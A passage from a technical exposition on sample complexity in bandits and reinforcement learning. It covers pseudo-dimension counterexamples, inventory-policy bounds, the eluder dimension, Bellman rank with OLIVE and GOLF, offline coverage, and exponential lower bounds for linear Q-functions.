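There are as many finite subsets of (0,1) as there are irrational numbers between 0 and η, so each finite set T can have its own code number h(T) in that range. For s between 0 and 1, f_T(s) is minus the number whose binary digits alternate between those of s and those of h(T). For example, if s begins 0.101 and h(T) begins 0.011, the next state begins −0.100111. For negative inputs, the function separates the digits again and returns 1 if s belongs to the set with that code and 0 otherwise. It maps 0 and 1 to themselves. From the second step on, the state is therefore 1 if s is in T and 0 if it isn't.

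The decoding rule is the same for all T. On positive inputs, mixing the digits of two numbers means adding a term that depends only on s and a term that depends only on T. So f_T is a fixed function plus a constant that depends on T. The class of constant functions has pseudo-dimension 1, and adding a fixed function does not change that. Yet the returns again shatter every finite set of start states, and the expected regret can be as high as β²/(1 − β) − η for any sample size.

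This example needs unlimited precision. With 64-bit codes there would be at most 2⁶⁴ policies, and their returns could shatter at most 64 scenarios. The spiked functions remain a problem even with 64-bit numbers, because T can still contain millions of points and the number of possible sets is extremely large.

### Inventory policies

Some real decision problems have a structure that keeps the returns simple. In *VC Theory for Inventory Policies*, Xie, Ma and Xin (2024) study a shop that orders stock over H periods and pays for unsold items and shortages. Each scenario is a real demand history, such as one year of sales. Demand does not depend on the shop's orders, so the shop can replay every policy on the same history without a simulator. A clinic can't do this with its records, because they don't show how a patient would have responded to a different treatment.

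Costs are averages per period. Xie and colleagues compare three classes of policies:

| Policy | Parameters | Dimension | Order of the error with N histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restock to a fixed level S every period | 1 | Pdim of the costs at most 2 | √(1/N) |
| Restock to S only when stock falls to s or below | 2 | Pdim of the costs at most of order log H | √(log H/N) |
| Restock to a different level in each period, no fixed charge per order | H | Pdim of the costs at least of order H; fat(γ) of the stock levels at most 2/γ + 1 | √(1/N) |

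With a single level S, the cost on any history is a convex function of S, so the levels with a cost below a threshold form an interval. As S increases, it enters and leaves each of m intervals at most once, which produces at most 2m + 1 patterns. Shattering m histories takes 2ᵐ patterns, so m is at most 2.

Policies with two parameters, s and S, are harder to learn because the timing of orders depends on S − s. Xie and colleagues use prime numbers to construct a lower bound. Demand is 1 per period for P − 1 periods, then 1/2 once, then 0. If S − s divides P, demand stops half a unit before the next order is due, and the shop can be left with a shortage for all remaining periods. For example, the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 give four histories, one for each prime, with P equal to the product of the other three. If S − s is the product of some subset of the primes, it divides P for exactly those histories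 whose prime is not in the subset. Two parameters therefore shatter four histories within about a hundred periods. The number of primes that can be used this way within H periods grows like log H/log log H, so any bound based on uniform convergence must grow with H.

The error of the class with H parameters does not grow with H. The proof is short if deliveries arrive immediately and the demands and levels Sₜ lie in [0,1]. Let D(t) be the total demand from period t until just before the last period. The stock after the last order is the largest value of Sₜ − D(t) over all periods t.

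Suppose the stock levels γ-shatter m histories with thresholds r₁, …, rₘ. For each history i, take a policy that is high on i and low on all others, and let tᵢ be the period that determines the stock on history i. On any other history j, the stock is at least the level for period tᵢ minus the demand since then. Subtracting the two inequalities gives

Dⱼ(tᵢ) + rⱼ ≥ Dᵢ(tᵢ) + rᵢ + 2γ

We number the histories from the latest tᵢ to the earliest. Total demand cannot fall as the time span grows, so Dᵢ(tᵢ) + rᵢ grows by at least 2γ from each history to the next. This sum starts at γ or more and ends at 1 − γ or less, so m is at most 1/(2γ), the same bound as for the non-decreasing functions. Each period's cost changes at most as fast as the stock, so the error bound also holds for the average cost.

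The pseudo-dimension is still of order H, because it also counts differences in cost that shrink as H grows. A bound based on it would require a number of histories proportional to H.

The result depends on there being no fixed charge for each order. Xie and colleagues construct a case with such a charge in which the fat-shattering dimension grows in proportion to H. With the charge, a slight change in one level can decide whether the shop places an order, so the cost jumps, much as the spiked policies jump at 0.

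## Is a finite dimension enough when the learner chooses its own data?

The shop in the previous section can replay every policy on the same demand histories. A clinic that learns from its own patients sees only the results of the treatments it gave, and it chose those treatments based on earlier results. Its examples therefore don't come from one fixed distribution, as they would have to for any of the supervised bounds so far to apply.

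### One good arm among K

Suppose the clinic has K treatments for a disease. Exactly one cures it (score 1), and the others do nothing (score 0). All patients respond alike, so there is no noise. Single-step problems like this are called bandits. Each treatment is an arm, and trying one is a pull. The class F contains one function for each candidate cure: fᵢ is 1 at arm i and 0 at all others. No function is 1 at two arms, so F cannot shatter two arms. Its pseudo-dimension is 1, and so is fat(γ) for every γ up to 1/2.

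Prediction is easy here because, if we draw arms uniformly, always predicting 0 is wrong with probability 1/K and needs no data. But the clinic has to give a treatment that works. Each failure rules out only one arm, so finding the good one takes up to K − 1 pulls. If every arm is equally likely to be the cure, any method fails at least (K − 1)/2 times on average, which is about 500 uncured patients when there are 1,000 treatments.

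The prediction error is small on average over all arms, but a policy puts all its weight on one of them. In *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, Russo and Van Roy (2013) use this example to show that the VC dimension cannot measure how much exploration a problem requires, and they propose the eluder dimension to measure it.

### The eluder dimension

An arm a is ε-independent of the arms a₁, …, aₙ if F contains two functions f and g with

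√( Σ (f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ))² ) ≤ ε and f(a) − g(a) > ε.

An arm a is ε-independent of the earlier arms if two functions in the class nearly agree on all of those arms but still disagree on a. The eluder dimension d_E(ε) is the length of the longest sequence of arms in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every arm is ε′-independent of those before it. The name comes from a politician who tries to elude reporters while telling them something new each time.

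In the example, take ε < 1 and go through the arms in order. For j < K, the functions fⱼ and f_K are both 0 at the first j − 1 arms and differ by 1 at arm j, so arm j is independent of its predecessors. Arm K is dependent on its predecessors, because any two distinct functions in F differ by 1 on at least one of the other arms. The same holds for any order of the arms, so the eluder dimension is K − 1. Russo and Van Roy give it as K, but under their definition the last arm doesn't count, because the values at the other arms determine its value.

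A class of yes/no functions shatters a set of arms if the result at each arm is still open for *every* possible combination of results at the others. In an eluder sequence, the result at each arm only has to be open for *some* combination of results at the earlier arms. In F, a cure at one arm determines the results at all the others, so F shatters no two arms. But a run of failures leaves the next arm open, which is enough for an eluder sequence.

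A class of functions can have a finite pseudo-dimension but an infinite eluder dimension. One example consists of the rules "the drug works at doses of at least a", for every threshold a, and the rule that the drug never works. This class has pseudo-dimension 1. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) shows that the class's eluder dimension is n when there are n possible doses. If we try the doses in increasing order and the drug keeps failing, the next dose may always be the first that works. If the dose can be any real number, the eluder dimension is infinite.

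### Two factors in the regret

Russo and Van Roy analyse optimistic algorithms. After each pull, such an algorithm fits a function by least squares and keeps every function in F whose squared distance from the fit, summed over the past pulls, is at most β. It then finds the highest value that any remaining function gives to any arm, and pulls that arm. If β is of order ln N, where N is a covering number of F, the true function stays in the set with high probability. The highest value in the set is then at least the true value of the best arm, so the reward lost by a pull is at most the width of the set at the pulled arm, which is the largest difference between two remaining functions there.

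How often can the width exceed ε? When it does, two remaining functions differ by more than ε at the new arm, although their total squared difference over all past pulls is at most 4β. Now sort the wide pulls into 4β/ε² + 1 groups (rounded down), and always put a new one into a group of which it is ε-independent. Such a group exists, because each group on which the arm depends adds more than ε² to the total squared difference, and so there are fewer than 4β/ε² of those. No group can grow beyond d_E pulls. The width therefore exceeds ε at most

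d_E (4β/ε² + 1)

times. Adding up the widths over n pulls gives a regret of order √(d_E × ln N × n), up to logarithms, so the average loss falls to ε after about d_E ln N/ε² patients.

The factor ln N/ε² also appears in supervised learning, and the factor d_E comes from exploration. For linear functions of D features, both d_E and ln N are of order D, so the clinic needs about D²/ε² patients, compared with D/ε² for supervised learning. The same bound holds on average for Thompson sampling, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best one given the data. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) derives this kind of result from the analysis of optimistic algorithms.

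The pseudo-dimension and the fat-shattering dimension can enter only through ln N, but N can be infinite even when both dimensions are finite, as they are for half-lines. This is because N counts the functions needed to approximate every function in the class closely at every arm, while Haussler's bound requires closeness only on average.

With a finite number m of arms, the pseudo-dimension d does bound ln N. If we place a grid of 1/ρ thresholds at each arm and record which of them f exceeds, two functions with the same record differ by at most ρ everywhere. By Sauer's lemma there are at most (em/(ρd))ᵈ records, so ln N is at most d ln(em/(ρd)). This is about 194 for d = 10, a million arms and ρ = 0.001.

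### More than one step

Wang, Salakhutdinov and Yang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, extend the argument to H steps. In each episode their algorithm fits Q-functions by least squares, starting from the last step, and adds the width at each state-action pair as a bonus. The regret over n episodes is at most of order

√( d_E² × ln N(F) × ln N(S×A) × H³ n )

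up to logarithms. N(S×A) is the number of state-action pairs needed to approximate all others in the eyes of every function in F.

One factor d_E comes from exploration, as before. The other comes from statistical estimation, because each regression target contains a bonus that the algorithm computed from the same data, so the proof has to cover all possible bonuses. To keep their number small, the algorithm computes the bonus from a subsample of about d_E ln N(F) state-action pairs, each of which adds ln N(S×A) to the logarithm of the cover's size. For linear functions, the total under the square root is D⁴H³n.

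The theorem also assumes that F contains the backup of every function from states to [0, H], which is a stronger condition than containing the backups of its own functions. The low-rank MDPs described earlier satisfy it.

### One good sequence of treatments

A problem with a long horizon can contain a bandit with an enormous number of arms. Suppose each patient has H visits with K possible treatments at each, and exactly one sequence of H treatments leads to a cure. For every sequence ℓ, let f_ℓ be 1 if the treatments so far plus the next one match the start of ℓ, and 0 otherwise. The class of these functions contains the true Q-function.

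The class still has pseudo-dimension 1, because it can't shatter any two state-action pairs. If one pair comes after the other on the same path, no function is 1 at the later pair and 0 at the earlier one. If no path contains both, no function is 1 at both. The class is also closed under the Bellman backup at every step, because the backup only replaces the last step's values with the true reward. Yet the clinic needs up to K^H − 1 episodes, or 1,048,575 for two treatments and 20 visits. This doesn't conflict with Levy and Mansour's bounds for contextual MDPs, which grow with the number of states, here over a million.

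Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, cite a general lower bound of order K^H of this kind, which holds even when ln|F| is small. Their paper looks for a property of the process that rules such cases out. In a contextual decision process the learner sees a context x at every step, such as an image or the patient's whole history. (In a contextual MDP, the context stays fixed for the episode.)

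### Bellman rank

Let a policy π choose the treatments before step h, and let the greedy policy of f choose them from step h on. The average Bellman error of f is

E(f, π, h) = expected value of f(x_h, a_h) − r_h − f(x_{h+1}, a_{h+1}).

It measures how inconsistent f's predictions at two neighbouring steps are on the patients who reach step h under π. It is 0 for every π when f is the true Q-function of an MDP.

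For each step h, these errors form a matrix with one row for each greedy policy and one column for each function. The Bellman rank M is the largest rank among the H matrices. In an MDP with finitely many states, each error is a sum over states of the probability that π reaches the state times the error of f there. Each matrix entry is then the inner product of two vectors of length |S|, so M is at most |S|. M can be far smaller than the number of contexts. If a robot moves in a small grid and the functions in F take only the current camera image as input, M is at most the number of grid positions, however many images there are.

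In the example with one good sequence, M is about K^(H−1). The error of f_ℓ at the last step appears only under policies that reach the last state on the path ℓ, so almost every such state increases the rank of the matrix.

### OLIVE

Jiang and colleagues' algorithm OLIVE (Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination) works in rounds:

1. Among the functions still in play, pick the f with the highest predicted value for new patients, and run its greedy policy.
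2. Estimate the average Bellman error of f at each step under this policy. If the errors add up to a small number, stop and return the policy.
3. Otherwise pick a step h where the error is large. Run the policy again for many episodes, but choose the action at step h at random.
4. Use these episodes to estimate the error of every remaining function at step h, and discard the functions with a large one.

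The predicted value of f minus the true value of its greedy policy equals the sum of the H errors in step 2, because neighbouring predictions cancel. The true Q-function is never discarded, so the optimistic prediction is at least the optimal value. If the errors are small, the policy is nearly optimal.

Without sampling error, every remaining function has error 0 under all the policies used in earlier rounds for step h, while the new f has a nonzero error under its own policy. That policy's row in the matrix is therefore not a combination of the earlier rows. This can happen at most M times for each step, so the algorithm stops. With sampling error, the proof instead uses the fact that each round shrinks the volume of the region containing the remaining functions by a factor of at least 5/3.

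OLIVE needs at most of order

M²H³K ln(|F|/δ)/ε²

episodes, up to logarithms, if the total reward lies in [0,1]. The statistical factor is ln(|F|/δ). One M counts the rounds, and the other arises because the errors must be accurate to about ε/(H√M). The factor K pays for the random action in step 3, which lets one batch of episodes test functions with different greedy actions.

### Infinite classes in OLIVE

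The algorithm uses f only through its greedy policy and through the value f predicts for the action that policy takes. Jiang and colleagues therefore supply a class Π of policies and a class G of state-value functions separately. The bound becomes

M²H³K² (Ndim(Π) + Pdim(G) + ln(1/δ))/ε²

up to logarithms. Ndim is the Natarajan dimension, which generalises the VC dimension to more than two actions. It needs its own term because, as the staircase functions showed, greedy policies can be arbitrarily rich when the values have pseudo-dimension 1. The square on K may be an artefact. For finite classes the proof uses the small variance of the estimates, and that step does not carry over directly.

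For M = 10, H = 5, K = 2, ε = 0.1 and two dimensions that add up to 40, the bound is 200 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Supervised learning contributes a factor of 40/ε² = 4,000, and exploration and the horizon contribute the other factor of 50,000.

The proof uses the size of F only to show that the estimated errors converge uniformly. A finite fat-shattering dimension of G should therefore also be enough, though Jiang and colleagues state the theorem only for the pseudo-dimension. OLIVE is impractical because it has to go through all functions in F.

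### The Bellman eluder dimension

Low Bellman rank and low eluder dimension cover different problems. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) combines them. It replaces the functions in the eluder definition with Bellman errors f − Tf′, where f and f′ are the estimates for neighbouring steps, and the arms with distributions over state-action pairs. A distribution is ε-independent of earlier ones if the squared means of some Bellman error under the earlier distributions sum to at most ε², but its mean under the new one exceeds ε in absolute value. The Bellman eluder dimension d_BE is the length of the longest sequence, at any step, in which each distribution is ε-independent of those before it. The distributions are either those that greedy policies produce or single state-action pairs, whichever gives the smaller dimension.

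Up to logarithms, d_BE is at most the Bellman rank in the form where π also chooses the action at step h. If F is closed under backups, d_BE is also at most the eluder dimension. Jin and colleagues construct problems where d_BE is at most 5 while the Bellman rank and the eluder dimension are both arbitrarily large. With one good arm among K, d_BE is again K − 1.

Their algorithm GOLF turns fitted Q-iteration into an optimistic method. It keeps every f whose squared loss against its own target is within β of the lowest loss any function in a second class achieves against that target. Subtracting this lowest loss removes the variance term, as in the method of Antos and colleagues, if the second class contains the backups of F. GOLF reuses the data from all earlier episodes, whereas OLIVE collects new data in each round.

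In the table, N is the covering number of the function classes involved, where two functions count as close only if they are close at every input. The bounds omit logarithmic factors. Wang and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at every step, while the other multi-step bounds assume a total reward of at most 1.

| Bound | Episodes for error ε | Statistics | Exploration | Assumed besides Q* in F |
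|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russo and Van Roy, one step | d_E ln N/ε² | ln N | d_E | nothing |
| Wang and colleagues | H³ d_E² ln N ln N(S×A)/ε² | d_E ln N ln N(S×A) | d_E | F contains the backup of every function |
| OLIVE, finite F | H³M²K ln N/ε² | ln N | M²K | nothing |
| OLIVE, infinite classes | H³M²K²(Ndim + Pdim)/ε² | Ndim + Pdim | M²K² | nothing |
| OLIVE with d_BE | H³ d_BE² ln N/ε² | ln N | d_BE² | nothing |
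| GOLF | H² d_BE ln N/ε² | ln N | d_BE | the second class contains all backups of F |

### Where the eluder dimension is too pessimistic

A large eluder dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. For the rules "the drug works at doses of at least a", one pull of the highest dose is enough, because if any dose works, that one does. The optimistic algorithm can still need n pulls, because it ranks all untried higher doses equally and may try them in increasing order.

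Li and colleagues show that a class of yes/no functions can have a large eluder dimension only if it contains a large copy of either the good-arm problem, which the star number measures, or the dose problem, which the threshold dimension measures. The eluder dimension is at least the larger of these two numbers and at most exponential in it. Li proves the corresponding result for classes of policies with two actions.

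Real-valued classes with a small pseudo-dimension can also contain a large copy of the good-arm problem. Take a single ReLU unit that computes 2 max(w·x − 1/2, 0) for a weight vector w of length 1. Its output is a non-decreasing function of w·x, so the class of these units has pseudo-dimension at most 100 when x has 100 coordinates. But 100-dimensional space contains more than a million unit vectors with pairwise inner products of at most 1/2. If these are the possible inputs and w is one of them, the unit outputs 1 at x = w and 0 at all the others. The lecture notes *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) also report an exponential eluder dimension for single ReLU units, but add that a different algorithm does better on the class they consider.

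Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, find a similar problem with logistic models, which pass a linear function through an S-shaped curve. The curve is nearly flat at its ends, and the eluder dimension grows exponentially with the bound S on the length of the weight vector. The explicit exponent is at most S/4300, so the result is about the rate of growth, not realistic values of S. They compute the dimension only over functions close to the true one, which reduces it to order D, up to logarithms. The regret bound still contains a factor of e^S, but in a term that hardly grows with the number of patients.

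### Which bandit problems are learnable?

*Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) proves that a class F of reward functions is learnable in noisy bandits if and only if its fractional covering number is finite for every Δ > 0. This number is the smallest N for which there is a fixed distribution over arms such that, for every f in F, an arm drawn from it has mean reward within Δ of the best arm's with probability at least 1/N. It is K for the good-arm problem and 1 for the dose problem.

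*A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) gives a simple learner that draws m arms, pulls each one (8/α²) ln(4m/δ) times, where α is the accuracy, and returns the arm with the highest average reward.

*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) proves that no dimension can determine which classes are learnable if its lower bounds have finite witnesses, meaning finitely many arms and functions. This rules out both the pseudo-dimension and the eluder dimension. For example, the good-arm problem is unlearnable with infinitely many arms, so any such dimension would have to be infinite, with a finite witness for every size. Adding one arm that has reward 1 under every function makes the problem trivial, but the old witnesses remain, so the dimension would still be infinite.

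In the noiseless setting, Hanneke and Yang (2023) found a class whose learnability can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of set theory. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) studies bandits in which an adversary picks a new function from F in every round, a case it describes as far less understood.

### Learning from records

A clinic that learns from old records does no exploration of its own, so it depends on how well the people who treated those patients explored. In Chen and Jiang's bound for fitted Q-iteration, ln|F| is the statistical term, and the concentrability coefficient C replaces the exploration factor. This is the C from fitted value iteration, except that it is now the largest ratio over state-action pairs instead of states.

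In the good-arm problem, C is K if doctors chose among the K treatments at random. With 1,000 treatments, it takes about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of including the cure, although the pseudo-dimension is 1. If the doctors never used two of the treatments, C is infinite, and if the cure is one of those two, no number of records is enough to tell which. Chen and Jiang prove that without a limit on C, efficient learning is impossible in general, even if the data are otherwise benign.

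The clinic often doesn't need a limit on C for every policy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives a two-armed example in which the good arm is common in the data. Suppose 99% of the patients got the good treatment and 1% got the bad one. A policy that always picks the bad treatment makes C equal to 100, but the ratio for the good policy is only 1.01. If the learner avoids rarely used treatments unless the evidence for them is strong, only the good policy's ratio needs to be small.

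Coverage also doesn't replace closure under the Bellman backup. Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019, and Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu proved in 2021, that a bounded C and a class containing the true Q-function are not enough. Under these conditions, the number of samples needed can grow polynomially with the number of states, which is too many when the states are patient records.

### Linear Q-functions can be exponentially hard

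Linear functions are the best case for every dimension of F discussed so far. With D features, the pseudo-dimension is D, and the eluder dimension is D up to a logarithm. If the reward of a single step is linear and free of noise, D pulls with linearly independent feature vectors determine the reward function. With several steps, the learner cannot observe Q*(s, a) this way. The total reward after (s, a) averages to Q*(s, a) only if all later treatments are optimal, and the learner doesn't yet know which ones are.

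*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) shows that this is a serious obstacle. The assumptions are generous to the learner: it knows the D features, Q* is exactly linear in them, and it can query a simulator. Yet any method that always gets within 9/128 of the optimal value needs, in the worst case, a number of queries of order

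min( e^((D−1)/128), 2^H ).

For D = 3,000 and H = 30 this is about a billion, while regression with pseudo-dimension 3,000 takes about 300,000 examples at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants. For D = 20 the first term is barely above 1, so the theorem gives no useful bound for small models.

The result also depends on the hard MDPs having exponentially many actions and on linearity being required only of Q*. The backups of other linear functions can fall outside the class, so GOLF's guarantee doesn't apply. The Bellman rank must also be large, since otherwise OLIVE would be efficient apart from its dependence on the number of actions. The earlier result that a restartable simulator makes value-based learning tractable must likewise assume more than that the class contains Q*.

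*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) proves an exponential lower bound for learners without a simulator, even if the best action in every state beats all others by a constant. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) recovers both results by a different method, for feature vectors of length at most 1.

A learner that has to fix its data in advance can need exponentially more data than one that chooses each action after seeing the last result. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows this with problems in which the best action lies in an unknown direction w and Q* is linear for every possible w.
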